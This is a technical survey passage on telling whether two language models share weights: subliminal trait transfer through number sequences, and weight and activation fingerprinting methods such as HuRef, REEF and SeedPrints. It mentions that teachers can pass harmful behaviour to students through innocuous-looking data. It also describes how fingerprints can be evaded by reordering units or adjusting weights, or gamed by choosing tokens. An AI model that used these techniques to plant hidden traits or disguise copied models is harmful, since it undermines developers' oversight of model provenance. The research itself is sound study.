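The evidence supports some real convergence between models, at least in which inputs they treat as similar. The extent and causes of this convergence are unsettled, but none of the proposed causes requires one model's weights to come from another's.

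### Similar mechanisms as evidence of shared weights

The more separately trained models converge, the less we can infer about two models' ancestry from similarities in their inner workings. This is because convergence raises the probability of a match between unrelated models, which is one term in the likelihood ratio. As with style, comparing inner workings therefore requires a reference set, ideally of unrelated models with a similar size, architecture and training text.

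Arbitrary details are better evidence than the general method. A network could use circles with 29 distinct spacings for addition modulo 59, and the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed relied mainly on three of them. If every set of three were equally likely, a separately trained network would have a 1 in 3,654 chance of using the same three, even if it also used the pizza method. The real chance may be higher, because training may favour some spacings.

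Even this match could have come from distillation. The spacings affect the logits, so a student that learns to reproduce its teacher's logits might well develop the same circles, even if it starts from fresh weights.

The order of the units in a layer has no effect on the outputs, so a student can't learn its teacher's order from answers or probabilities, however many it is trained on. Fine-tuning, by contrast, normally leaves each unit in its place. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ possible orders, so two models are very unlikely to share one by chance. If their units do correspond one to one in the same order, the models probably share trained weights or started from the same random numbers. A different order doesn't show that the models are unrelated, because anyone who has copied a model can reorder its units without changing its answers.

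## Whether hidden transfer of traits shows shared initial weights

A student model can't learn the order of its teacher's units from the teacher's text, but it can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with that trait. This is called subliminal learning. A model can imitate the visible style of an unrelated model, but subliminal learning at first seemed to require that both models start from the same weights. If it did, a successful transfer would be strong evidence that two models had the same starting weights.

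### The number experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the main experiment works:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt that tells it to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
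4. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

After training only on numbers, the student may name cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and a teacher can pass on harmful behaviour as well as a preference for cats.

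*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer failed when the teacher and student started from different weights. Transfer also became much weaker when researchers shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers. The numbers therefore seemed to carry a signal that only a student with the same starting weights as the teacher could pick up.

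In the experiment with Qwen, the student's initial weights are those of a finished chat model, so it shares ancestry with its teacher. But "initial weights" can also mean the random numbers from which pre-training begins, and two models that share only those numbers don't share ancestry as defined earlier.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student with the teacher's starting weights must move towards the teacher. In a simplified version of the argument, both models start from the same weights, and training shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Training then changes the teacher's outputs on $x$ by about $J\Delta_T$.

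The student now takes one step of gradient descent, the basic training method, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of $\eta$, its weights shift by

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T.$$

Multiplying the two shifts entry by entry and adding the results shows whether they point in a similar direction:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

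The right-hand side can't be negative, whatever the input. If the teacher's shift was a gradient step on some task, the student's step also tends to improve the student at that task, even though the student trained on something else.

For example, if a network outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and training shifts the teacher's weights by (0.2, 0.1), the teacher's output for the input (1, −1) rises by 0.1. A student with a step size of 1 then shifts its weights by (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the student still moves towards the teacher overall, because the dot product of the two shifts is positive ($0.02-0.01=0.01$). For the input (1, −2), the teacher's output doesn't change, so the student learns nothing.

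The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The student starts from the teacher's starting weights.
- The shifts are small enough for the outputs to change in proportion to the weights.
- The student takes a single gradient step.
- The outputs it trains on reveal at least part of the teacher's shift.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local result that doesn't guarantee what happens over a long training run. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student.

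The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. The proof doesn't apply to models that start from different weights, but transfer between them could still happen for another reason, so the theorem doesn't let us infer shared ancestry from transfer.

#### Many small steps

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the theorem's explanation holds beyond the first step. Their small network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

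Across 100 repetitions, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the extra outputs equally well. Small components that mostly point in the same direction can therefore add up to a large change in ability.

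### Why a preference might not cross between models

The theorem doesn't explain how numbers can transmit a preference for cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, much like the directions researchers use to edit a model's tone. They measured the average shift that the teacher's system prompt caused in its activations, and called it a steering vector. The student learned a similar vector during fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers.

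Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they added the vector to a teacher without the system prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired the preference. In a test with 16 animals, the vectors for four of them had no effect on Qwen's stated preferences, and none of those four preferences transferred.

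One steering vector can change both which animal a model prefers and which numbers it writes. This link may be specific to that model, so numbers that lead one model to prefer cats may not give another any particular preference. Blank and colleagues found that steering Qwen with such a vector helped it predict numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait, but steering OLMo, a separately trained model, towards that trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

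*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initialization is necessary for hidden transfer. On this view, the teacher turns a preference into shifts in its numbers almost as a random network would, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from those shifts.

Even when the teacher and student are identical models, the student may learn something slightly different from the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A test for only the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss some of what the student learned.

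### Varying one shared property at a time

Earlier evidence suggested that some hidden transfer could cross between model families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes ordinary-looking text that passed on positive sentiment about New York City and Ronald Reagan, among other subjects. But ordinary text can carry subtle hints in its meaning that any language model could learn from, so number sequences are a harder test.

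Tang and colleagues ran that test on base models whose training they could compare in detail. Most were versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, had it write number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 of them. They then measured the probability that each student named that animal on 50 new prompts.

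Every student had a matched control, trained the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had not been given the preference. The gain is the student's probability minus the control's. For each pair of base models, the researchers tried several teachers (usually 10) and at least 30 training recipes, because transfer between different models often worked only with some combinations.

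#### Counting runs that beat every control

An average over so many recipes could hide a real effect in a few of them. Tang and colleagues therefore counted a run as an exceedance if its student gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same animal and pair of base models. For example, if the highest control reached 2%, a student at 3% counted, but a student at 1.5% did not, even if its own matched control was at 0.5%.

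Some runs will beat every control by luck. To find out how many, the researchers shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times among runs with the same models and recipe, and recounted after each shuffle. The table gives the share of runs beating every control that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded.

| What the teacher's and student's base models share | Runs | Runs that beat every control | Upper limit from chance | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
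|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 6,000 | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 12,120 | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 6,000 | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 26,879 | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 1,050 | 86% | 5.9% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not corpus | 2,100 | 37% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, but not initial weights | 1,050 | 48% | 5.8% | 3.4 |
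| OLMo: neither | 2,100 | 37% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 9,600 | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 5,520 | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row (p = 0.00005, the lowest value that 20,000 shuffles can give), so it doesn't require any of these shared properties. The gains in the last column exclude runs that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain. Still, the 160-million-weight models initially gave each animal a probability of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, so even a gain of 0.8 points is noticeable.

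The rows differ in their mix of animals and training recipes, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of each property. Direct comparisons with matching recipes are more reliable. In Pythia, the preference for dogs rose about 8 points more on average when models shared only their initial weights than when they shared only their data order. Sharing only the data order did not raise the preference detectably more than sharing neither.

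By the figures in the table, a shared corpus mattered at least as much as shared initial weights in OLMo, but the differences between the three groups of non-identical models weren't statistically significant. The tests also used only one preference, for elephants. Shared initial weights made no detectable difference in OLMo, though they helped in the other family of models.

#### A repeated training run

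The researchers also repeated Pythia-160M's original training with the same initial weights, data order and software version, but on different hardware. Small numerical differences can accumulate during training. Transfer between the repeat and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared initial weights but had different data orders. So the strong transfer within a single model depends on its trained weights, and repeating the same training procedure isn't enough to reproduce it.

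Tang and colleagues had to train some models themselves because the published Pythia variants were mislabelled. Three were documented as having new initial weights but had received the original model's weights by the first training step. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have taken transfer between these models and the original as evidence that shared initial weights don't matter.

#### What the numbers carried

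Part of the signal lay in how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. The researchers replaced the numbers in the training text with random draws that matched these frequencies, which removed any dependence on the prompt or on earlier numbers. The new sequences kept 40–92% of the within-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

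Tang and colleagues also tried distillation on token probabilities, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, the preference passed between different Pythia models as readily as within one model. It also passed in 26 of 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family.

This kind of transfer is less hidden than its name suggests, because the student received the probability that the teacher gave to the word "bear", even in text about something else. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model almost vanished.

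#### Limits of the small models

Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and neither Pythia nor the OLMo models in these tests had learned to follow instructions. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after 20 passes through the number sequences, but that much training also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Training did little of this damage to OLMo, which has a billion weights. The traits were all simple preferences for animals, trees or colours. The experiments disprove the claim that shared initial weights are always necessary, but they don't show how often a trait would pass between two commercial chatbots.

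### Whether the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues questioned whether subliminal learning reveals much about models in general. Their title calls it an artifact of LoRA. This method of fine-tuning leaves the original matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the width of $B$ and the height of $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 requires training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

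Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, rose to a peak and then declined. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it that way.

The system prompt mattered too. One student that was trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The lower figure is not far above the 8.9% that Qwen scored without any training on numbers.

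Other experiments contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning when the teacher's trait comes from a vector added to its activations. Tang and colleagues found transfer with an ordinary fine-tuned teacher. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M students with plain stochastic gradient descent and transferred preferences for dogs and, more weakly, for lions.

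The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, seems to explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues found no transfer at any of eight learning rates when they used full fine-tuning with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer requires this per-weight adjustment, because stochastic gradient descent failed in their tests. Tang and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent also works with LoRA, if the learning rate is several hundred times higher than the best one for AdamW.

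LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't its only cause. Transfer may fail just because the researchers used the wrong rank, optimizer or learning rate.

### Successful transfer as evidence of shared weights

Suppose an observer fine-tunes a copy of a candidate model on numbers from an anonymous model, and the copy acquires one of the anonymous model's odd preferences. The observer can use Tang and colleagues' results to estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this transfer is if the two models share initial weights than if they don't. The transfer would prove that the models share initial weights only if it couldn't happen without them.

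If success only requires beating every control, the likelihood ratio in Pythia is 97/19, or about 5, against a model with different initial weights and a different data order. A success would then raise a prior probability of 10% to about 36%. Against a model that shares only the candidate's initial weights, the ratio is about 2. In OLMo, the ratio is about 2.3 against either alternative.

A large gain is much better evidence than a small one. About 48% of the runs within a single Pythia model beat every control and gained more than 35 points. Among runs between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, only about 1% beat every control and gained more than 9.4 points. Beating every control with a gain above 35 points would therefore be roughly 50 or more times as likely within one model as between two such models. But this estimate comes from only four base models,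 despite thousands of runs, and the largest gain between two of them was 61 points.

The ratios also apply to identical models, but an observer would usually be looking for a fine-tuned descendant. Blank and colleagues tested two models from one OLMo family, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Steering each model towards a trait helped it predict the other's text, including its numbers. This suggests that signals can still carry over between close relatives, although the test measured prediction, not the transfer of a preference.

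A failed transfer is weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, even though the teacher and student had identical weights. Tang and colleagues found that early versions of Pythia passed preferences to copies of themselves only weakly. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than in the other, so a failure may mean only that the observer chose the wrong model as the student.

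## Reading shared ancestry from the weights themselves

If both models' weights are public, comparing them is the most direct test of shared ancestry, since it doesn't rely on inference from what the models write. Related models began as copies of the same trained weights, and fine-tuning usually changes those weights only slightly. A student that starts from fresh random weights can learn its teacher's answers, but this training does not tend to move its individual weights towards the teacher's.

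Developers of open models have a practical reason to run such tests, because anyone can download their weights, alter them and publish the result under another name. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that some developers have falsely claimed to have trained a model from scratch, and cites the case of Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

### Cosine similarity and reordered weights

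The simplest test lists all the weights of each of two models and calculates the cosine similarity between the lists. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's first LLaMA-7B with 14 other models of the same size in this way. The ten models descended from LLaMA-7B, including one trained further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, all scored above 0.995. The four trained separately scored at most 0.015.

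Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning LLaMA while pushing its weights away from their original direction. When the similarity to the original weights had fallen to 0.97, the model's average score on eight benchmarks had dropped from about 62 to 40. A copy is still easy to recognise after ordinary training, and forcing its weights away from the original during training damages the model.

But someone who wants to disguise a copy doesn't have to train it. As the small ReLU network showed earlier, reordering a layer's units changes the file without changing the function. Take a block with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

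$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\5&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ contains one hidden unit's input weights, and each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ contains one unit's output weights. If we swap the units, we get

$$W'_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

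The block computes exactly what it did before, but the cosine similarity between the two lists of eight weights is −0.81. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat. The cosine similarity between each model and its base fell by 0.93 to 0.99, which removed nearly all of the evidence of shared ancestry.

The result can also depend on how the tester lines up the two lists. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *REEF* a similarity of 0.025 between Llama-2-7B and its descendant WizardMath-7B, while Tong and colleagues report 1.000. One possible cause of the difference is an added token, which would shift all the later numbers in one list by thousands of places.

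### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury avoid the problem of reordered units by comparing products of matrices. A transformer passes a list of $d$ numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds corrections to the list instead of replacing it. In the part of a layer that they examine, called a residual block, $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the $d$ numbers into inputs for the hidden units, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the units' outputs into a correction. Their method has five steps:

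1. Multiply the matrices of each block to get $M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, which has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units, as described earlier, doesn't change $M$.
2. Remove the part of $M$ that lies along the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(M)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the remainder is $R=M-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}I$.
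3. Divide $R$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result, $\phi$, is the block's signature.
4. Multiply the signatures of corresponding blocks entry by entry, add up the results, and average over the $L$ blocks:

$$s(A,B)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle\phi^A_\ell,\phi^B_\ell\big\rangle.$$

5. Check whether the suspect outscores every model in the reference set.

An algorithm matches the blocks by finding the pairing with the highest total. The full method also gives less weight to blocks whose component along the identity is small.

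#### A worked example

In the example with two hidden units, both the original and the swapped version have the product

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is −6, so step 2 subtracts −3 from each diagonal entry. The remainder has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its squared entries add up to 4, so step 3 divides it by 2.

Suppose someone swaps the units and then fine-tunes the copy, which changes one output weight from 5 to 6. The lower-left entry of $M$ rises from 1 to 2, and the copy scores 0.94 against the original.

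Now suppose an independent model's product has the rows (−3, 1) and (−1, −3). Without step 2, its cosine similarity with the original product would be 0.86, mostly because both have large negative numbers on the diagonal. After step 2, the score is 0.

Separately trained networks do share such a component, and it is usually negative. A test based on its strength alone had an AUROC of 0.417, worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury suggest that the component appears because each block learns only a correction, so coordinated changes to the two matrices build up along the diagonal. They call this explanation plausible but not proven. Removing the component made less difference in their language models than in the example, reducing the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

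### Results for descendants and distilled students

The first benchmark consists of small networks trained on artificial numerical tasks. In its 30 related pairs, one network is a copy of the other that Thakur and Khoury fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or added noise to. The other 22 pairs are unrelated, including the six with distilled students mentioned earlier. The second benchmark has 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights each, trained on children's stories. AUROC was 1.0 on both benchmarks, so every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one.

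| Language model compared with the original | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, changes merged | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Trained further on the same stories | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Student distilled into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent model | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

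The students scored no higher than independent models, as the definition of weight ancestry requires. But the students had not imitated their teachers very closely. They agreed with their teachers on the most likely next token 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more than independent models did. The experiment therefore didn't test students that were nearly indistinguishable from their teachers.

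Plain cosine similarity also had an AUROC of 1.0 on both benchmarks. The new method outperforms it only when someone has disguised the copy. On the numerical networks, reordering and rescaling the units reduced the AUROC of cosine similarity to 0.80, while the centred signature stayed at 1.0. Even without any disguise, CKA, which compares activations, reached only 0.83 on these networks and 0.86 on the language models.

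In a further test with 159 pairs of numerical networks, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.58, after pruning had removed 85% of the weights. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.20. These networks are narrow, so their signatures have far fewer entries than a language model's, which makes random matches more likely.

#### Llama 2 and its relatives

Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama-2-7B with the three descendants and seven independent models described earlier. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995, Vicuna-7B 0.996 and CodeLlama-7B 0.336. CodeLlama's low score reflects its extensive further training, which Zhang and colleagues put at about 500 billion tokens.

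None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. The paper's text puts all seven below 0.00005, but its table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. If the remainders were independent random numbers, scores of about ±0.00004 would be typical for models of this size, so the other six are at the level of chance. OpenLLaMA's score is higher than that, but CodeLlama's is more than 800 times OpenLLaMA's.

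OpenLLaMA is a useful reference because its developers set out to reproduce Meta's original LLaMA. Even so, with seven references, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, or 12.5%. This p-value greatly understates the strength of the evidence because it is based on rank and ignores the size of the gap.

### What the signature cannot compare or detect

The method only works on two models with the same number of layers and the same width, so it can't compare Llama-2-7B with its pruned descendant Sheared-Llama. It also requires access to both models' weights. The networks in the benchmarks are tiny by current standards.

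The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. A tester who finds a match between two companies' models still needs release dates or other records to work out who copied whom. A middling score could come from long further training, as with CodeLlama, or from a model that inherited only some of its blocks. When Thakur and Khoury copied some blocks into an independent network, the score rose with the share of copied blocks but didn't identify which blocks were copied.

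Someone who knows about the test can try to evade it. In an experiment with small networks, the researchers adjusted a copy's weights to lower its score while preserving its behaviour as far as possible. Lowering the score to that of an independent network raised the copy's error by only 1.5%, and pushing it reliably lower raised the error by 12%. It is unknown how much this would degrade a large language model.

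Someone can also disguise the network without changing its answers by reordering the $d$ numbers that pass between layers, instead of the hidden units, as long as they make the same change throughout the network. In the example, this turns the product into one with the rows (−4, 1) and (1, −2). The remainder then has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and its score against the original is 0.

Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating these numbers would defeat the signature, but say it would also change the answers of models such as Llama, which multiply each number by its own learned scale. This is true of most rotations, but not of reordering the numbers, because the scales can be reordered with them. They tested only changes to the hidden units, so their results don't show that the signature would survive reordering these numbers.

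### HuRef and other comparisons of weights

Zeng and colleagues had already described this kind of reordering in 2023, and their method, HuRef, cancels it by including the token embeddings. These are the lists of $d$ numbers with which a model represents its tokens before the first layer. If someone reorders the $d$ numbers throughout the network, the embeddings change in the same way. With the embeddings of selected tokens as the rows of $\hat X$, one of HuRef's products is

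$$M_f=\hat X\,W_1W_2\,\hat X^{\top},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ correspond to $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with rows and columns exchanged. Each entry of $M_f$ belongs to a pair of tokens, so the order of the $d$ numbers no longer matters. Two more products do the same for the attention matrices. The method uses the 4,096 rarest tokens that occur in a standard collection of text, because further training is likely to change their embeddings least.

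The tester then compares these products by cosine similarity. LLaMA-7B's ten descendants scored between 0.91 and 1.00, and the four independent models scored at most 0.03. A neural network can also turn the products into a picture of a dog, which lets a company publish a recognisable fingerprint without revealing its weights.

HuRef shows little sign of mistaking similar training for ancestry. The highest score among the independent models, 0.03, belonged to Llama 2, which comes from the same company as LLaMA. Long further training is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 0.26 for CodeLlama and 0.23 for Llemma, a descendant with about 700 billion tokens of further training. They treat scores this low as failures, but both are well above what Zeng and colleagues found for independent models. A tester who used a reference set instead of a fixed threshold might well have recognised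 both models as descendants.

The choice of tokens creates another weakness. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack that selects tokens to make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look like Llama-2-7B, without changing either model. Someone could use this to falsely accuse a competitor, so the parties to a dispute should agree on the tokens in advance.

*SELF* and several other methods avoid the dependence on tokens by comparing singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and don't change when its rows or columns are reordered. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on 29 pairs for one such method, and the same for an adapted version of HuRef. Wang and colleagues use the singular values of products of attention matrices, which also lets them compare models with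 different numbers of layers.

But singular values leave out the directions, so two models with similar training could have similar values by coincidence. In Thakur and Khoury's benchmark of language models, where the unrelated models had the same architecture, data and training recipe, comparing singular values gave an AUROC of only 0.73. One of Wang and colleagues' two scores was 0.50 for Llama-2-7B and the unrelated OPT-6.7B, but about 0.95 or higher for fine-tuned descendants.

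In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) keep more of the information. They combine a matching algorithm with a version of CKA that compares weights instead of activations to undo the effects of deliberately rearranging the weights. The method separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without error and took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

### REEF and similar activations

REEF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs the weights only to run both models. The tester runs the two models on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and records the activations of a chosen layer in each. The score is the CKA between the two tables of activations. Unlike the centred signature, REEF can compare a model with a much smaller pruned descendant.

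In the main comparison, descendants of Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. REEF also worked on the models that were hard to identify with HuRef, with CodeLlama and Llemma both scoring above 0.99. The Sheared-Llama models scored at least 0.93.

Later tests were less favourable. Wang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 0.85 to 0.89 with four of its descendants but 0.83 with the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B. This may be an example of the convergence described earlier between separately trained models.

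Imitation can also raise the REEF score. FuseLLM-7B learned from the output distributions of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B's and close to zero with those of the other two, so it evidently inherited weights only from Llama. Yet REEF gives it 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, far above the average for unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues count these scores as successes because they want to find every model that contributed. But the scores can mislead someone tracing weight ancestry, because learning from another model's outputs can look like partial inheritance.

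### SeedPrints and the random start

SeedPrints, the method of Tong and colleagues mentioned earlier, looks for traces of the random numbers from which a model's training began. Even before training, a network gives some of its outputs consistently lower values than others, and which ones depends on the random start. The tester looks for what remains of this pattern:

1. Feed both models the same sequences of random numbers in place of token embeddings.
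2. Record each model's final internal representation, and find the positions with the lowest average values.
3. Keep the positions that are on both models' lists, and measure whether their relative values rise and fall together across the inputs.
4. Compare these correlations with those of random data, and call the models related if the p-value is below 0.01.

Tong and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from four random starts on about 10 billion tokens, and the method matched each trained model to its own starting weights. The p-values ranged from 0.0006 to less than one in a billion with a t-test. When they compared trained models with starting weights from a different start, no p-value was below 0.01. The trained models had all seen the same text in the same order, but these comparisons don't show whether shared training data can cause a false match, because one model in each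 pair was untrained.

SeedPrints might also match two separately trained models that share only their initial random numbers, which doesn't count as shared ancestry. Its distillation results don't settle whether it would match an imitator, because the distilled models in its main benchmark started from the original's weights.

### A test with similar training

To test whether similar training can cause false matches, researchers need unrelated models that learned from the same text. Tong and colleagues did this with small models. They trained a base model on web text, then trained copies of it on either children's stories or computer code. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that started from different random weights and saw the web text in a different order.

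The table gives each model's similarity to the base, along with the p-value from SeedPrints. One method in the table, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how widely the weights in each layer's attention matrices spread around their average. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), this spread remains very stable as training continues. Tong and colleagues counted a similarity of at least 0.8 as a match.

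| Model compared with the base | HuRef | REEF | Attention spread | SeedPrints p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant, trained further on stories | 0.996 | 0.759 | 1.000 | Below $10^{-80}$ |
| Unrelated, trained further on stories | 0.012 | 0.658 | 0.950 | 0.90 |
| Descendant, trained further on code | 0.123 | 0.557 | 0.489 | Below $10^{-60}$ |
| Unrelated, trained further on code | 0.026 | 0.580 | 0.445 | 0.83 |

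SeedPrints was right in all four cases. At the threshold of 0.8, HuRef missed the descendant trained on code, but still gave it almost five times the score of the unrelated model. No threshold for REEF would have separated the two correctly, because the unrelated model trained on code scored higher than the descendant.

The attention spread falsely matched an unrelated model trained on the same kinds of text, with a clearly wrong score of 0.950. In the same experiment with Qwen-style models, it scored both unrelated models above 0.91, so it was wrong about three of the four unrelated models in total. A profile with one number per layer for each type of matrix contains little information, and similar training can easily produce similar profiles.

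On a benchmark of 58 public models, by contrast, the attention spread had an AUROC of 0.995, the highest of any method. HuRef reached 0.994, SeedPrints 0.992 and REEF 0.914. Most of the unrelated models on that benchmark came from different developers or had different sizes, so a method could separate them by architecture or training recipe.

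## What compression preserves and how to measure it

Compressed models can show whether a measure detects ancestry or only similarity, because their developers know where they came from. A quantized or pruned copy descends from the original, even though its weights have changed. A student distilled into fresh weights can behave much like its teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Thakur and Khoury's weight signature detects ancestry, with high scores for quantized and pruned language models and scores near zero for students. Measures of outputs, style and internal features depend on how much a copy has changed, so a heavily compressed copy can look unrelated to its original.

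### Rounding and pruning four weights

The simplest way to quantize a model is to round each weight to the nearest available level. With 4 bits, the levels are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, multiplied by a step size $s$. In the version that Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, describes, the software finds the largest weight feeding a unit, ignoring signs, and divides it by 7 to get $s$. It then replaces each weight $w$ with

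$$\hat w=s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right).$$

If a unit has input weights of 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the step is the largest weight divided by 7, or 0.10. The file stores the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0, which stand for 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. With 8 bits, the software divides by 127 instead, so the step is much smaller.

Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Suppose a unit's weights have sizes 0.70, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, and its inputs are usually about 1, 1, 6 and 1. The products are then 0.70, 0.33, 0.72 and 0.04, so Wanda keeps the small third weight because its input is large.

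| Version of the unit | Weights | Weighted sum for inputs 1, 1, 6, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.33, 0.12, 0.04 | 1.13 |
| 8 bits | 0.700, −0.331, 0.121, 0.039 | 1.14 |
| 4 bits | 0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Half removed by magnitude | 0.70, −0.33, 0, 0 | 0.37 |
| Half removed by Wanda | 0.70, 0, 0.12, 0 | 1.42 |

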